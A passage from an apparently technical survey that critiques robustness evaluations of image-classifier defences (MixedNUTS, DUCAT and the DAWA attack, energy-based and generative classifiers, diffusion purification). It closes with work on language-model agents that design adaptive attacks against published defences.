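An attacker targeting only the robust network would choose image A, where the cat's lead is only 0.05. But the mixture classifies image A correctly and image B incorrectly. To fool the mixture, the attacker needs one image that pushes both networks towards the same wrong class, even if the robust network still classifies it correctly.

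Mixtures can still keep most of the robust network's robustness because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Their correct answers often score above the threshold, while many of their mistakes on clean images fall below it, so the standard network can correct them. Standard networks, by contrast, are often most confident when an attacker has fooled them.

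### A weight that changes with the image

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) proposed adaptive smoothing in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. The method adds a third network that chooses $\alpha$ for each image. They adapted this network from a detector of adversarial images so that it can give the robust network more weight when an image looks attacked.

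The third network gives the attacker another target, because the threshold for the robust network's margin depends on $\alpha$. The threshold is 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.9$ and 0.67 at $\alpha = 0.6$, so an image with a margin of 0.4 is safe at the first weight and can fail at the second, even if the robust network's output stays the same. The attack therefore has to include the third network when it computes gradients.

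Bai and colleagues trained the third network on an adaptive version of AutoAttack, then tested the system with white-box PGD, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks. They conclude that the system withstands the types of attack used in training. They also cite earlier work in which such a detector failed against types of attack missing from its training data, and a real attacker could use such attacks.

### MixedNUTS

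*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the third network and reshapes the outputs of the other two. It replaces the standard network's probabilities with a one-hot vector, which has a 1 for the predicted class and 0 for every other class. This gives the standard network as much influence as possible on clean images, where it is usually right. The attacker gains little from the change, because a fooled standard network usually gives the wrong class a probability close to 1 already.

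For the robust network, they first rescale each image's logits to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each rescaled logit $u$ then becomes

$$M(u) = s \cdot \mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^p \qquad\text{with}\qquad v = \mathrm{GELU}(u + c)$$

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings negative ones close to zero. Raising the result to the power $p$ then shrinks small values further and enlarges big ones.

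In effect, MixedNUTS switches between the two networks according to the robust network's margin. On CIFAR-100, the settings are $s = 0.612$, $c = -2.14$, $p = 3.57$ and $\alpha = 0.986$, which give a margin threshold of about 0.014. If the highest rescaled logit is 5 and all the others are below 2.5, the 5 becomes about 26 and the rest become almost zero. The robust network's margin is then nearly 1, and it determines the answer. If the top two logits are 3.2 and 3.0, they become about 0.43 and 0.16, with the other 98 still near zero. The margin is then only 0.004, so the standard network determines the answer.

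Bai and colleagues chose $s$, $p$ and $c$ by trying 512 combinations. They attacked the robust network and recorded its smallest margin on each image it still classified correctly. They required 98.5% of those margins to stay above the threshold for the two CIFAR datasets, and 99% for ImageNet. Of the combinations that met this requirement, they chose the one that left the fewest of the robust network's mistakes on clean images above the threshold. The standard network can correct the mistakes that fall below the threshold, which were about half of them on CIFAR-100 but only about a third on CIFAR-10.

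### Attacking MixedNUTS

Tiny changes to the image almost never alter the one-hot list, so the list blocks the gradient, as rounding does. The true gradient therefore gives an attack no information about how to fool the standard network, which is the easier of the two to fool. The flat part of GELU can also weaken the gradient from the robust network.

Bai and colleagues describe a suitable attack in an appendix. They build a differentiable stand-in for the mixture:

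$$\tilde f(x) = \log\big((1-\alpha_d)\,g + 0.9\,\alpha_d\,h + 0.1\,\alpha_d\,h^M\big)$$

Here $g$ is the standard network's ordinary probabilities, $h$ is the robust network's probabilities from its raw logits, and $h^M$ is the robust network's probabilities after the transformation. The weight $\alpha_d$ comes from the same search, run without the transformation. AutoAttack's gradient attacks transfer from the stand-in, a simplified copy with the same network weights. They use its gradients to create images, which the real MixedNUTS then classifies. The Square attack runs directly on the real MixedNUTS.

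Including the raw logits in the stand-in, along with the transformed ones, lowered MixedNUTS's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. Square broke 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed when the stand-in used only the transformed logits, but none when it also included the raw ones. A second version of the attack, which used the stand-in for BPDA instead of transfer, was weaker by 0.1 to 0.4 points on all three datasets.

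Square can be too weak to reveal a small error, but the margin rule provides another check. If the recorded margins were the true minimums, MixedNUTS should keep at least 98.5% of the robust network's accuracy under attack, or 99% on ImageNet. Its accuracy should then be at least 70.0% on CIFAR-10, 42.0% on CIFAR-100 and 59.0% on ImageNet. The attack reduced accuracy to slightly below all three thresholds, so it broke some images that the recorded margins had suggested were safe. This is good evidence that the gradients were useful, though it doesn't rule out a stronger attack lowering accuracy further.

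Each cell in this table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. The robust figures all come from AutoAttack or an adapted version of it.

| Dataset | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS | Adaptive smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 95.23% / 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
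| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | – |

The standard networks in MixedNUTS have no robust accuracy. The mixture is most worthwhile on CIFAR-100, where it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it gains 1.92 points and loses 1.36. Adaptive smoothing used the same two networks on CIFAR-100 but a different robust network on CIFAR-10, so the two methods can be compared fairly only on CIFAR-100. MixedNUTS runs both networks on every image, which takes 25% more computation than the robust network alone on CIFAR-10 and twice as much on ImageNet.

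### Worse than its rivals against transfer attacks

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested nine robust ImageNet classifiers, including MixedNUTS, with 14 black-box attacks at 4/255. MixedNUTS had the second-highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but it did much worse against the black-box attacks than classifiers ranked below it. Against seven of those attacks, it did worse than even plain adversarially trained networks from 2020, which keep only 25% to 38% accuracy under AutoAttack.

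All seven attacks generate their images using ordinary networks. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these images also fool the standard network inside the mixture. The margin rule supports this, because the standard network determines the prediction when the robust network has low confidence. In those cases, an image that fools the standard network changes the mixture's prediction.

The finding is less damaging than it sounds. The seven attacks changed the plain networks' predictions on only 1.2% to 2.8% of images, so a classifier could do worse than that and still have a low failure rate. Djilani and colleagues also count any changed prediction as a success, even on images the classifier had already got wrong. Many of the correct answers that MixedNUTS loses may be ones that only its standard network had got right. Its clean accuracy is 2.56 points higher than the robust network's, so its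 accuracy would have to fall by more than that before it gave fewer correct answers than the robust network alone.

The choice of substitute matters, as it did in the transfer tests by Awad and colleagues. One attack changed the robust network's predictions on 0.53% of images with an ordinary substitute and on 8.16% with a robust one. An organisation that worries mainly about low-effort transfer attacks should test a mixture with both kinds of substitute, since a ranking by AutoAttack doesn't measure this difference.

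### Dummy classes

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with four different methods and found that up to 40% of the attacked images were misclassified by every network. They concluded that adversarial training is too strict when it gives an attacked image the same label as the clean one.

The DUCAT defence doubles the number of outputs. A CIFAR-10 network gets twenty, with each class paired with a dummy class, such as "cat" with "dummy cat". The network goes through ordinary adversarial training for the first 105 of 130 passes through the data, then switches to new labels. Under these, a clean picture of a cat is labelled 75% cat and 25% dummy cat, and an attacked one is labelled 100% dummy cat. When the classifier is used, a final step maps "dummy cat" back to "cat".

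Adding DUCAT to standard PGD training on ResNet-18, a small network, raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Robust accuracy seldom improves that much without extra data, and when it does, clean accuracy usually falls.

### An attack that succeeds without changing the answer

Suppose that, partway through an attack on a cat picture, the logits are 3 for "dummy cat", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the next highest. This already meets a standard attack's goal, because "cat" no longer has the highest logit, and many programs would stop here and keep the image. But the classifier's final step turns "dummy cat" into "cat", so its answer is still correct.

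Letting the attack continue may not help. If we ignore the remaining classes, the softmax probabilities are 0.245 for cat, 0.665 for dummy cat and 0.090 for dog, so cross-entropy pushes the dummy's logit up about seven times as hard as the dog's. The CW margin loss works even less well for the attack, because it raises only the strongest logit other than the correct one, which is the dummy's. This probably explains why accuracy was 73.03% after 100 steps with CW but only 62.71% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy.

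With $K$ real classes and $y+K$ for the dummy of class $y$, the attack has succeeded only when

$$\max(z_y,\ z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

In the example, the left side is 3 and the right side is 1, so the attacker must still close a gap of 2. The right side includes the dummies of other classes because a prediction of "dummy dog" becomes "dog", which is wrong for a picture of a cat.

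Yu and colleagues designed their attack, DAWA, around this condition. Its loss adds two cross-entropies, one for the correct class and one for its dummy, on logits rescaled in the same way as in MIFPE:

$$L = w\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,\, y) + (1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat z,\, y+K) \qquad w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

Here $\hat z$ is the rescaled logits. The weight $w$ moves towards whichever of the pair has the higher logit, and the program treats it as a constant when computing gradients. With $c = 2$, the example gives $w = 0.12$, so 88% of the weight falls on the dummy. The rescaling changes nothing here, because the two highest logits are already exactly 1 apart. The two losses then push the logits like this:

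| Class | Logit | Push from cross-entropy | Push from DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | −0.76 | +0.13 |
| Dummy cat | 3 | +0.67 | −0.22 |
| Dog | 1 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

A cross-entropy attack raises the logit that keeps the answer correct, while DAWA lowers it. If the "cat" logit becomes the highest again, DAWA shifts most of the weight to it. Yu and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 0.1 to 100, and about 2 worked best on the main DUCAT network. At 100, the loss switches abruptly between the two classes, and the attack was weaker.

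### From 58.61% to 29.52%

The table compares each of three CIFAR-10 versions of DUCAT with the same training method without dummy classes. MART and Consistency-AT are variants of adversarial training. The first column comes from Wang and colleagues.

| Training method | AutoAttack, no dummy classes | AutoAttack, DUCAT | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.74% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
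| MART | 46.70% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

DAWA went below AutoAttack's final figure after three steps on the PGD version. Yu and colleagues gave PGD, CW and MIFPE the same number of steps, step-size schedule and momentum as DAWA, so DAWA's advantage over those three comes from its loss and the corrected success condition.

All three networks are less robust than the same kind of network without dummy classes, by 7 to 17 points. The same is true on CIFAR-100, where the PGD version's accuracy fell from 25.20% under AutoAttack to 10.55%, well below the 25.02% of plain PGD training. DUCAT therefore gained clean accuracy but lost robustness, possibly because the network learned partly to recognise images made by its training attack, which is easier than resisting every allowed change. An early version by Wang and colleagues, which gave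 clean images no dummy share in their labels, did exceptionally well against ten-step PGD but collapsed under AutoAttack.

The paper on DAWA reports accuracy for the PGD version of 32.01% under 100 untargeted steps and 29.52% under 1,000 steps that also try specific wrong classes. The figures quoted earlier for the same two settings, 35.60% and 26.42%, come from a chart in the same paper, which also gives 56.80% for AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The table's PGD and AutoAttack figures match those that Wang and colleagues had published as averages over three training runs, so the chart may show a single network. In both sets of figures, accuracy is about 30 points lower under DAWA than under AutoAttack. The true accuracy is probably lower still, especially on CIFAR-100, where going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered it by another 6 points.

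### What the original evaluation left out

Wang and colleagues considered whether an attacker could get around the dummy classes. They argue that a white-box attacker knows the network but not the final step that maps each dummy class back to its real class, because that step is not part of the network's computation. They add that a defender could shuffle the pairs of real and dummy classes, so that the attacker would not know which dummy belongs to "cat".

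The shuffled pairing would be a poor secret because an attacker with the weights could run PGD on a few cat pictures and see which extra output rises. Wang and colleagues accept that repeated queries could reveal the pairs, so the pairing fails the test that Carlini and colleagues set for secrets. The threat model should therefore include the final step.

They also ran a targeted attack, with ten steps of PGD towards one randomly chosen class per image. DUCAT's accuracy was 70.23% when the target was a real class, compared with 65.10% under the untargeted attack, and they concluded that targeted attacks were no more dangerous. But a single random target is a very weak test. The plain PGD-trained network scored 73.02% on it, although an untargeted attack had reduced that network's accuracy to 51.81%. The test is more useful for comparing the two networks, because DUCAT did almost 3 points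 worse than plain training when the attack aimed at another real class, despite starting with nearly 6 points more clean accuracy.

Checks for gradient masking could easily have missed the problem, because the gradients were accurate but the attacks used them to optimize the wrong objective. Under AutoAttack, DUCAT's accuracy fell from 58.61% at 8/255 to 28.00% at 16/255 and 6.74% at 32/255, as would be expected without gradient masking.

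### Attack the final decision

An evaluator can avoid this mistake by first writing the whole classifier as a single function from an image to the answer that the user receives. The attack should take both its loss and its test for success from that function. For a mixture, this means the blended probabilities, including any network that sets the weight. For dummy classes, the evaluator can reduce the $2K$ logits to $K$ by keeping the higher of each pair:

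$$Z_c = \max(z_c,\ z_{c+K})$$

In the example, "cat" gets 3 and "dog" gets 1, if "dummy dog" is no higher than 1. Any standard attack can run on these $K$ logits, and its usual success condition is then correct. Yu and colleagues don't report running AutoAttack this way. Doing so would show how much of DAWA's advantage over AutoAttack comes from the corrected goal and how much from the weighting. Taking the maximum passes the gradient through only one logit of each pair at a time, so a smooth version of the maximum may work better, as it did in DAWA.

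It also helps to count the images that the attack records as successes but the complete classifier still classifies correctly. If there are more than a few, the attack is optimizing the wrong objective, and extra steps or restarts won't fix it.

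## Classifiers with a generative model inside

The remaining hybrids contain a generative model, which learns what images look like as well as, or instead of, how to tell classes apart. Such a model might detect that an attacked image is unlikely, or even repair it. It also makes gradients harder to compute, and many of the best robustness figures for these classifiers were measured using attacks with poor gradients.

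### One set of logits, two jobs

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gave the logits of an ordinary network a second meaning. In their joint energy-based model (JEM), the logit $f_y(x)$ sets both the probability of class $y$ and the probability of seeing image $x$ at all:

$$p(x, y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z} \qquad\qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}$$

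$Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It can't be computed in practice, but it cancels when the first formula is divided by the second, which leaves the usual softmax for $p(y \mid x)$. The "energy" of an image is $-\log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$, so likely images have low energy.

If one image has logits (6, 2, 1) and another has (16, 12, 11), an ordinary classifier gives the first class a probability of 0.976 for both. A JEM assigns the second image a probability density $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times that of the first.

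Besides minimizing cross-entropy, training adjusts the weights to lower the energy of real images and raise that of artificial ones. The program makes each artificial image by starting from noise or an earlier artificial image and taking 20 small, slightly random steps towards lower energy. Adversarial training also makes images by following gradients, and Grathwohl and colleagues give this similarity as one reason to expect robustness. Another reason is that a JEM can take a few of the same steps from an image before classifying it, which may move an attacked image back to a more likely one nearby.

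The attack on the JEM used PGD with 40 steps and 20 restarts on 300 CIFAR-10 images. It passed gradients through the JEM's refinement steps and averaged over five random draws. The JEM was much more robust than an ordinary network, but it was still less robust than adversarially trained networks at many perturbation budgets. Its robustness was greater with ten refinement steps than with one or none. Its clean accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for an ordinary network.

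PGD also beat two attacks that use no gradients, and Grathwohl and colleagues took this as evidence that the refinement was not hiding the gradient. But they had used only the version with one refinement step to check that five draws were enough, so their test of the most robust version was less thorough.

In later tests at 8/255, the JEM's accuracy under AutoAttack was 8.20% in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) and 4.28% in *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Both papers list the plain network's clean accuracy, so these figures were probably measured without refinement.

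### Adding adversarial training to a JEM

Jiang and colleagues compared the energy of clean images with that of the same images after an attack. The average gap was 10.18 for an ordinary network, 5.93 for a JEM and 1.46 for a PGD-trained network. Their method, EB-JDAT, trains a JEM to close the gap. At each update, it takes five steps to find a high-energy version of each image within 8/255 of the original, then adjusts the weights to lower that energy. It keeps the JEM's training on artificial images and adds a cross-entropy loss on the attacked versions of the real images.

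The better of two versions reached 90.39% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 66.30% under AutoAttack, using a WideResNet-28-10 and no extra images. (The paper's introduction gives 68.76% under AutoAttack, but its results list that figure under 20-step PGD.) The best of nine adversarial training methods in the same comparison scored 55.52%. A lead of almost 11 points over similar networks calls for a closer look, and several details of the evaluation are odd:

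- Jiang and colleagues list the untargeted DLR attack as part of AutoAttack, where the standard version has the targeted one. For the other version of EB-JDAT, the full set of attacks left 64.61%, no lower than the 64.46% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy alone. The targeted attack usually finds a few more points.
- FAB alone left 90.52%, slightly above the clean accuracy, so it seems to have broken nothing.
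- With both energy terms switched off, leaving what they call standard adversarial training, the network still scored 62.96%. The energy terms therefore explain less than 2 points of the lead. The rest must come from something else in the training or the testing.

Transfer attacks left EB-JDAT with only 39.06% accuracy, well below the white-box figure, but this apparent warning sign is probably harmless. The paper doesn't give the budget for the transfer attacks, but it was probably larger than 8/255. They also cut a TRADES network to 22.57%, while white-box PGD at 8/255 left a TRADES network with 56.10%. At 16/255, white-box Auto-PGD leaves EB-JDAT with 30.63%, which is lower than the transfer result, as it should be.

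Accuracy also falls steadily as the budget grows, to 2.29% at 32/255. EB-JDAT is probably largely robust, since it includes adversarial training, but the 66.30% figure needs to be confirmed with targeted Auto-PGD.

### Choosing the class that best explains the image

A generative classifier has no separate rule for telling classes apart. It learns a model of the images in each class and asks which class makes the image in front of it most likely. Bayes' rule turns the answers into class probabilities:

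$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{c} p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}$$

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders, which describe each image with a short list of numbers. They reasoned that an attacked image lies far from normal images of the wrong class, so the model for that class should assign it a low likelihood. The same likelihoods can also be used to detect and reject unusual images.

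The purely generative versions classified fewer than half of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so Li and colleagues tested them on MNIST and on distinguishing aeroplanes from frogs. On these tasks, they were more robust than comparable ordinary networks. For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, Li and colleagues built a version that applies the generative classifier to features from an ordinary network.

Li and colleagues argued that gradient masking was not the cause. The classifier ends in the usual softmax, so standard white-box attacks run on it directly, and the researchers added sanity checks for masking. By later standards this is not enough, because a defence can pass such checks and still mask its gradients, as the noise-injection networks did. The attacker also did not know about the detector, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who tries to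 avoid it.

Tramèr and colleagues broke the ten-class version of this generative classifier by attacking only one of the four terms in its score. They did not show that the MNIST and two-class results were wrong, but the argument that the classifier's robustness did not come from gradient masking failed when it was properly tested on the ten-class version.

The scale of the scores is another reason for caution. An image's log-likelihood sums contributions from every pixel, so its values under two classes can easily differ by more than 17. When the difference is that large, cross-entropy loses much of its gradient in 32-bit arithmetic.

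### Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN is a purifier built on a generative adversarial network, whose generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. It uses gradient descent to search for the list whose picture is closest to the input, then passes that picture to the classifier. The generator has learned to make only clean digits, so the attacker's changes should disappear.

The Defense-GAN paper reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST under Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, but accuracy fell to 55% under the BPDA attack of Athalye and colleagues. When BPDA computes gradients, it skips Defense-GAN's search for a generated image that matches the input, which avoids the vanishing or exploding gradients that the search produces.

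Athalye and colleagues also found adversarial examples among the images the generator can produce. A perfect search would return these images unchanged, so it would not make the classifier safe. Part of the remaining 55% comes from errors in the search, which are a poor basis for a security claim.

### Cleaning an image with a diffusion model

DiffPure, the best-known diffusion purifier, first buries the attacker's changes in noise:

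$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets how much of the image remains. After 100 of the 1,000 steps in a common noise schedule, the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 on the 0–255 scale, five times the attacker's budget of 8. A diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps, most of which also add a little fresh noise, and only the resulting image is passed to the classifier.

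Choosing the amount of noise involves a trade-off. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that more noise lowers clean accuracy because the model reconstructs the image less faithfully, but that with too few steps, the attacker can easily compute gradients.

A white-box attacker has to differentiate through all of this. With 100 denoising steps, one gradient passes through the diffusion model 100 times. An attack with 100 steps and ten random draws per step needs 1,000 such gradients, or 100,000 passes through the diffusion model for each image. Storing every intermediate value for even one gradient can exceed a graphics card's memory, so evaluators took shortcuts:

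- BPDA treats the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds this reasonable for blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much.
- The adjoint method recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, which saves memory. Its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary gradient computation fits in memory.
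- Checkpointing stores only the image after each denoising step. Working backwards, the program reruns one step at a time to recover the values it needs. This gives the exact gradient for the price of running the purifier again.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) compared BPDA with gradients computed directly, through either the full purification process or a surrogate, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% when PGD used adjoint gradients and 46.84% when it used the surrogate. Both attacks averaged over random draws, with 20 per step in the standard setting.

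| Purifier | BPDA | Direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18% | 0% |

AutoAttack was weaker than PGD here and left DiffPure with 63.60% robust accuracy. Its Auto-PGD component decides when to shrink its steps by comparing losses, and random noise probably disturbs that comparison. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with averaged gradients for these defences.

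Chen and colleagues got nearly the same figure with a different method. Their attack used 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients from checkpointing, and it lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier, also judged the earlier attacks on DiffPure insufficient and used the same remedy.

### Errors in the exact gradients

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found mistakes even in earlier programs meant to compute exact gradients. Rounding in a common software library could make a program rerun each denoising step at a slightly different time from the original. Some programs averaged too few draws because they purified copies one after another. For purifiers such as GDMP, which guide the denoising by repeatedly comparing the picture with the original input, the programs left out the gradient through that comparison.

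Kassis and colleagues also objected to how evaluators counted successes. Most evaluators had purified the final attacked image once and checked the answer, so the result depended partly on luck. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already pointed out in *DiffHammer* (2024) that an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the classifier gets a purified copy wrong 10% of the time, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success.

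A strict count therefore treats an image as broken if any of ten purified copies fools the classifier. Kassis and colleagues also tried a majority vote over the ten copies, which gives the defender the benefit of averaging. These are their results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, on 256 images:

| Test | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier code, strict count | 36.91% | 31.05% |
| Corrected code, strict count | 17.19% | 7.03% |
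| Corrected code, majority vote | 39.45% | 16.80% |

The earlier figures come from PGD and the corrected ones from AutoAttack, so better gradients may not explain the whole drop.

Which count to use depends on the threat model. A spammer can resend a message until it gets through, so the strict count suits a spam filter. The majority vote is closer to the usual meaning of robust accuracy, but it measures a different defence from the original DiffPure, one that needs ten times the computation. By either count, DiffPure is far less robust than the best adversarially trained networks.

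MimicDiffusion, the most extreme case, generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original attack lacked them, so it had no meaningful gradient to follow. Reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With correct gradients and 128 copies of each image, it fell to 25.78% by majority vote and 2.73% by the strict count.

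Researchers disagree about why purification fails. Kassis and colleagues use a theorem to argue that the attack steers the diffusion model into producing adversarial images. The theorem shows only that a correct gradient attacks the whole chain, which is true of any differentiable defence, so the case against DiffPure rests on the measurements. Chen and colleagues observed that some of the perturbation survived purification, but that attacked images did not make the diffusion model generate a different class. They attribute the failure to the fragile classifier behind the purifier.

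*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) supports the view that purifiers remove little of the adversarial perturbation. When the attacker knew the random draws, the purifiers could not remove it, so their robustness had come mainly from the attacker's inability to predict those draws. An attacker can weaken that protection by averaging gradients over many draws.

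Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that changes smooth patches of an image and limits the change with LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, instead of a norm. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 copies. This result doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 8/255, because the attack's threat model is different. *TARO* (2026) proposes a newer purifier and reports that it resists this attack much better than two standard purifiers, whose accuracy falls to 0%.

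### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

If the classifier behind the purifier is the weak point, a designer can remove it. A diffusion classifier adds noise $\epsilon$ to the image and asks the diffusion model to predict that noise, once for each class label. If the image shows a cat, the prediction should be most accurate when the model is told to expect a cat. With $\epsilon_\theta$ for the model's prediction, the classifier picks

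$$\hat y = \arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon\big\|_2^2$$

where the average covers many noise levels $t$. This is a generative classifier, because the prediction error stands in for how unlikely the image is under each class.

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports 79.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a perturbation budget of 0.05 (nearly 13/255), for a classifier made from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. A version trained further on attacked images scored 82.81%. But the paper states that all the attacked images were made using a separate ResNet50. AutoAttack never used the diffusion classifier's gradients or scores, so 79.52% is its accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from another network.

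The same paper reports that PGD images made against the ResNet50, with the same budget, reduced the untrained diffusion classifier's accuracy much further, to 42.30%. PGD would normally do less damage than AutoAttack, but AutoAttack can stop as soon as it fools the ResNet50, whereas PGD may have pushed each image further. Whatever the reason, 42.30% is a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy than 79.52%, and both were available when the paper appeared. The further-trained version kept 70.02% accuracy against the PGD images, but its training had included images from the same kind of attack.

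The strongest white-box evaluation found for this design is Chen and colleagues' test of a diffusion classifier on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with perturbations of up to 8/255. They changed the network to predict all ten classes at once, which made attacks computationally practical. They also added a cleaning stage that changes each image by up to 8/255 to increase its likelihood under the diffusion model. AutoAttack updated the images in every row below.

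| Classifier | Gradient | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion classifier alone | Exact | 93.55% | 35.94% |
| With one cleaning step | Exact | 90.71% | 69.53% |
| With one cleaning step | BPDA | 90.71% | 69.92% |
| With five cleaning steps | BPDA | 89.85% | 75.67% |
| Ordinary network with cleaning | BPDA | 87.89% | 71.68% |

Chen and colleagues report 75.67% robust accuracy, almost 5 points above an adversarially trained network on the same images. Exact gradients through the cleaning stage require second derivatives, and there was only enough memory to compute them for one cleaning step. With one step, attacks using BPDA's approximate gradients did almost as well as attacks using exact ones, so Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA was good enough for testing with five steps.

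That is a large extrapolation, because errors in the approximation can build up over several steps. The last row adds to the doubt because cleaning alone gave an ordinary network 71.68%, so most of the reported robustness comes from the one component that no exact attack has tested at full length. BPDA had also left DiffPure with 81.45%. Chen and colleagues tried another adaptive attack that favoured images the cleaning stage would leave unchanged, but it was weaker than BPDA.

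They add that choosing a single random noise level for each cleaning step greatly improved robustness, partly because it added randomness. A re-test should therefore use exact gradients and average over the random noise levels. No other team appears to have published such a re-test.

The claim that diffusion classifiers resist unfamiliar attacks is also weak. It relies heavily on StAdv, which bends an image slightly instead of changing its colours. StAdv cut the accuracy of networks adversarially trained against L∞ or L2 changes to about 5% or less, and that of a network trained with a perceptual measure of change to 39.65%. The plain diffusion classifier scored 93.55%, the same as its clean accuracy, so the attack may not have been working against it.

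The plain classifier's 35.94% is the most reliable of these results. It shows that a diffusion model can give some robustness without adversarial training, and far more than a JEM. The 69.53% with one cleaning step is promising and, on 512 images, statistically indistinguishable from the adversarially trained network's 70.90%. The evidence does not yet support the claim that a diffusion classifier beats adversarial training at 8/255.

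## Using AI agents to test defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot" be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. That argument rules out automation by a fixed program such as AutoAttack, but not by one that picks its strategy after examining the defence. Researchers have since tried two kinds of adaptive program. One searches through combinations of known techniques, and the other is a language model that writes the attack itself.

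### Searching through known techniques

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) presents a search program called Adaptive AutoAttack. The program first looks for a copy of the defence that is easier to attack. It tries BPDA at every possible position in the network, then deleting each layer, and keeps the change that most helps a standard Auto-PGD attack.

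The program then searches for the best attack on that copy, varying the algorithm, the loss, the number of steps and the use of EOT. It first tries the candidates on a small sample of images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the sample and repeats until one attack is left. It then searches for another attack for the images on which the first one failed. It checks every adversarial example on the real defence. The candidates include weak attacks such as FGSM, because these can sometimes evade a detector that catches strong ones.

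On 10 of 24 defences, the search found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. On the other 14, it did about as well or slightly better. The search is limited mainly by its list of techniques. For example, it can delete a layer only if the layer's input and output have the same shape. Removing CrossMax was the key step in attacking Ensemble Everything Everywhere, but the search could not have done this because CrossMax turns scores from many layers into one set. Yao and colleagues say they automated only part of the process and that experts still have to invent new techniques.

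*ARMOR* (Lee, Korgialas and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to tune three older attacks for each image and blend the results. This fits the attack to the image, but an adaptive attack has to fit the defence.

### A benchmark made of real defences

An agent is a language model that can read and write files, run code and choose its next action from the output. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether agents can design adaptive attacks against published defences. They narrowed 612,495 papers down to 211 that proposed sufficiently different defences and came with code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Some papers had several defences or several versions of the code, so the benchmark has 51 real implementations.

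It also has 24 teaching versions of defences from the research literature, rewritten to be as short and clear as possible. They come from a self-study course that Google published in 2020.

For each defence, the agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 0.3 for MNIST) and 1,000 images. It must return 1,000 altered images within the budget, using any method and any amount of computation. Giving the agent the paper did not help and sometimes made the attack weaker.

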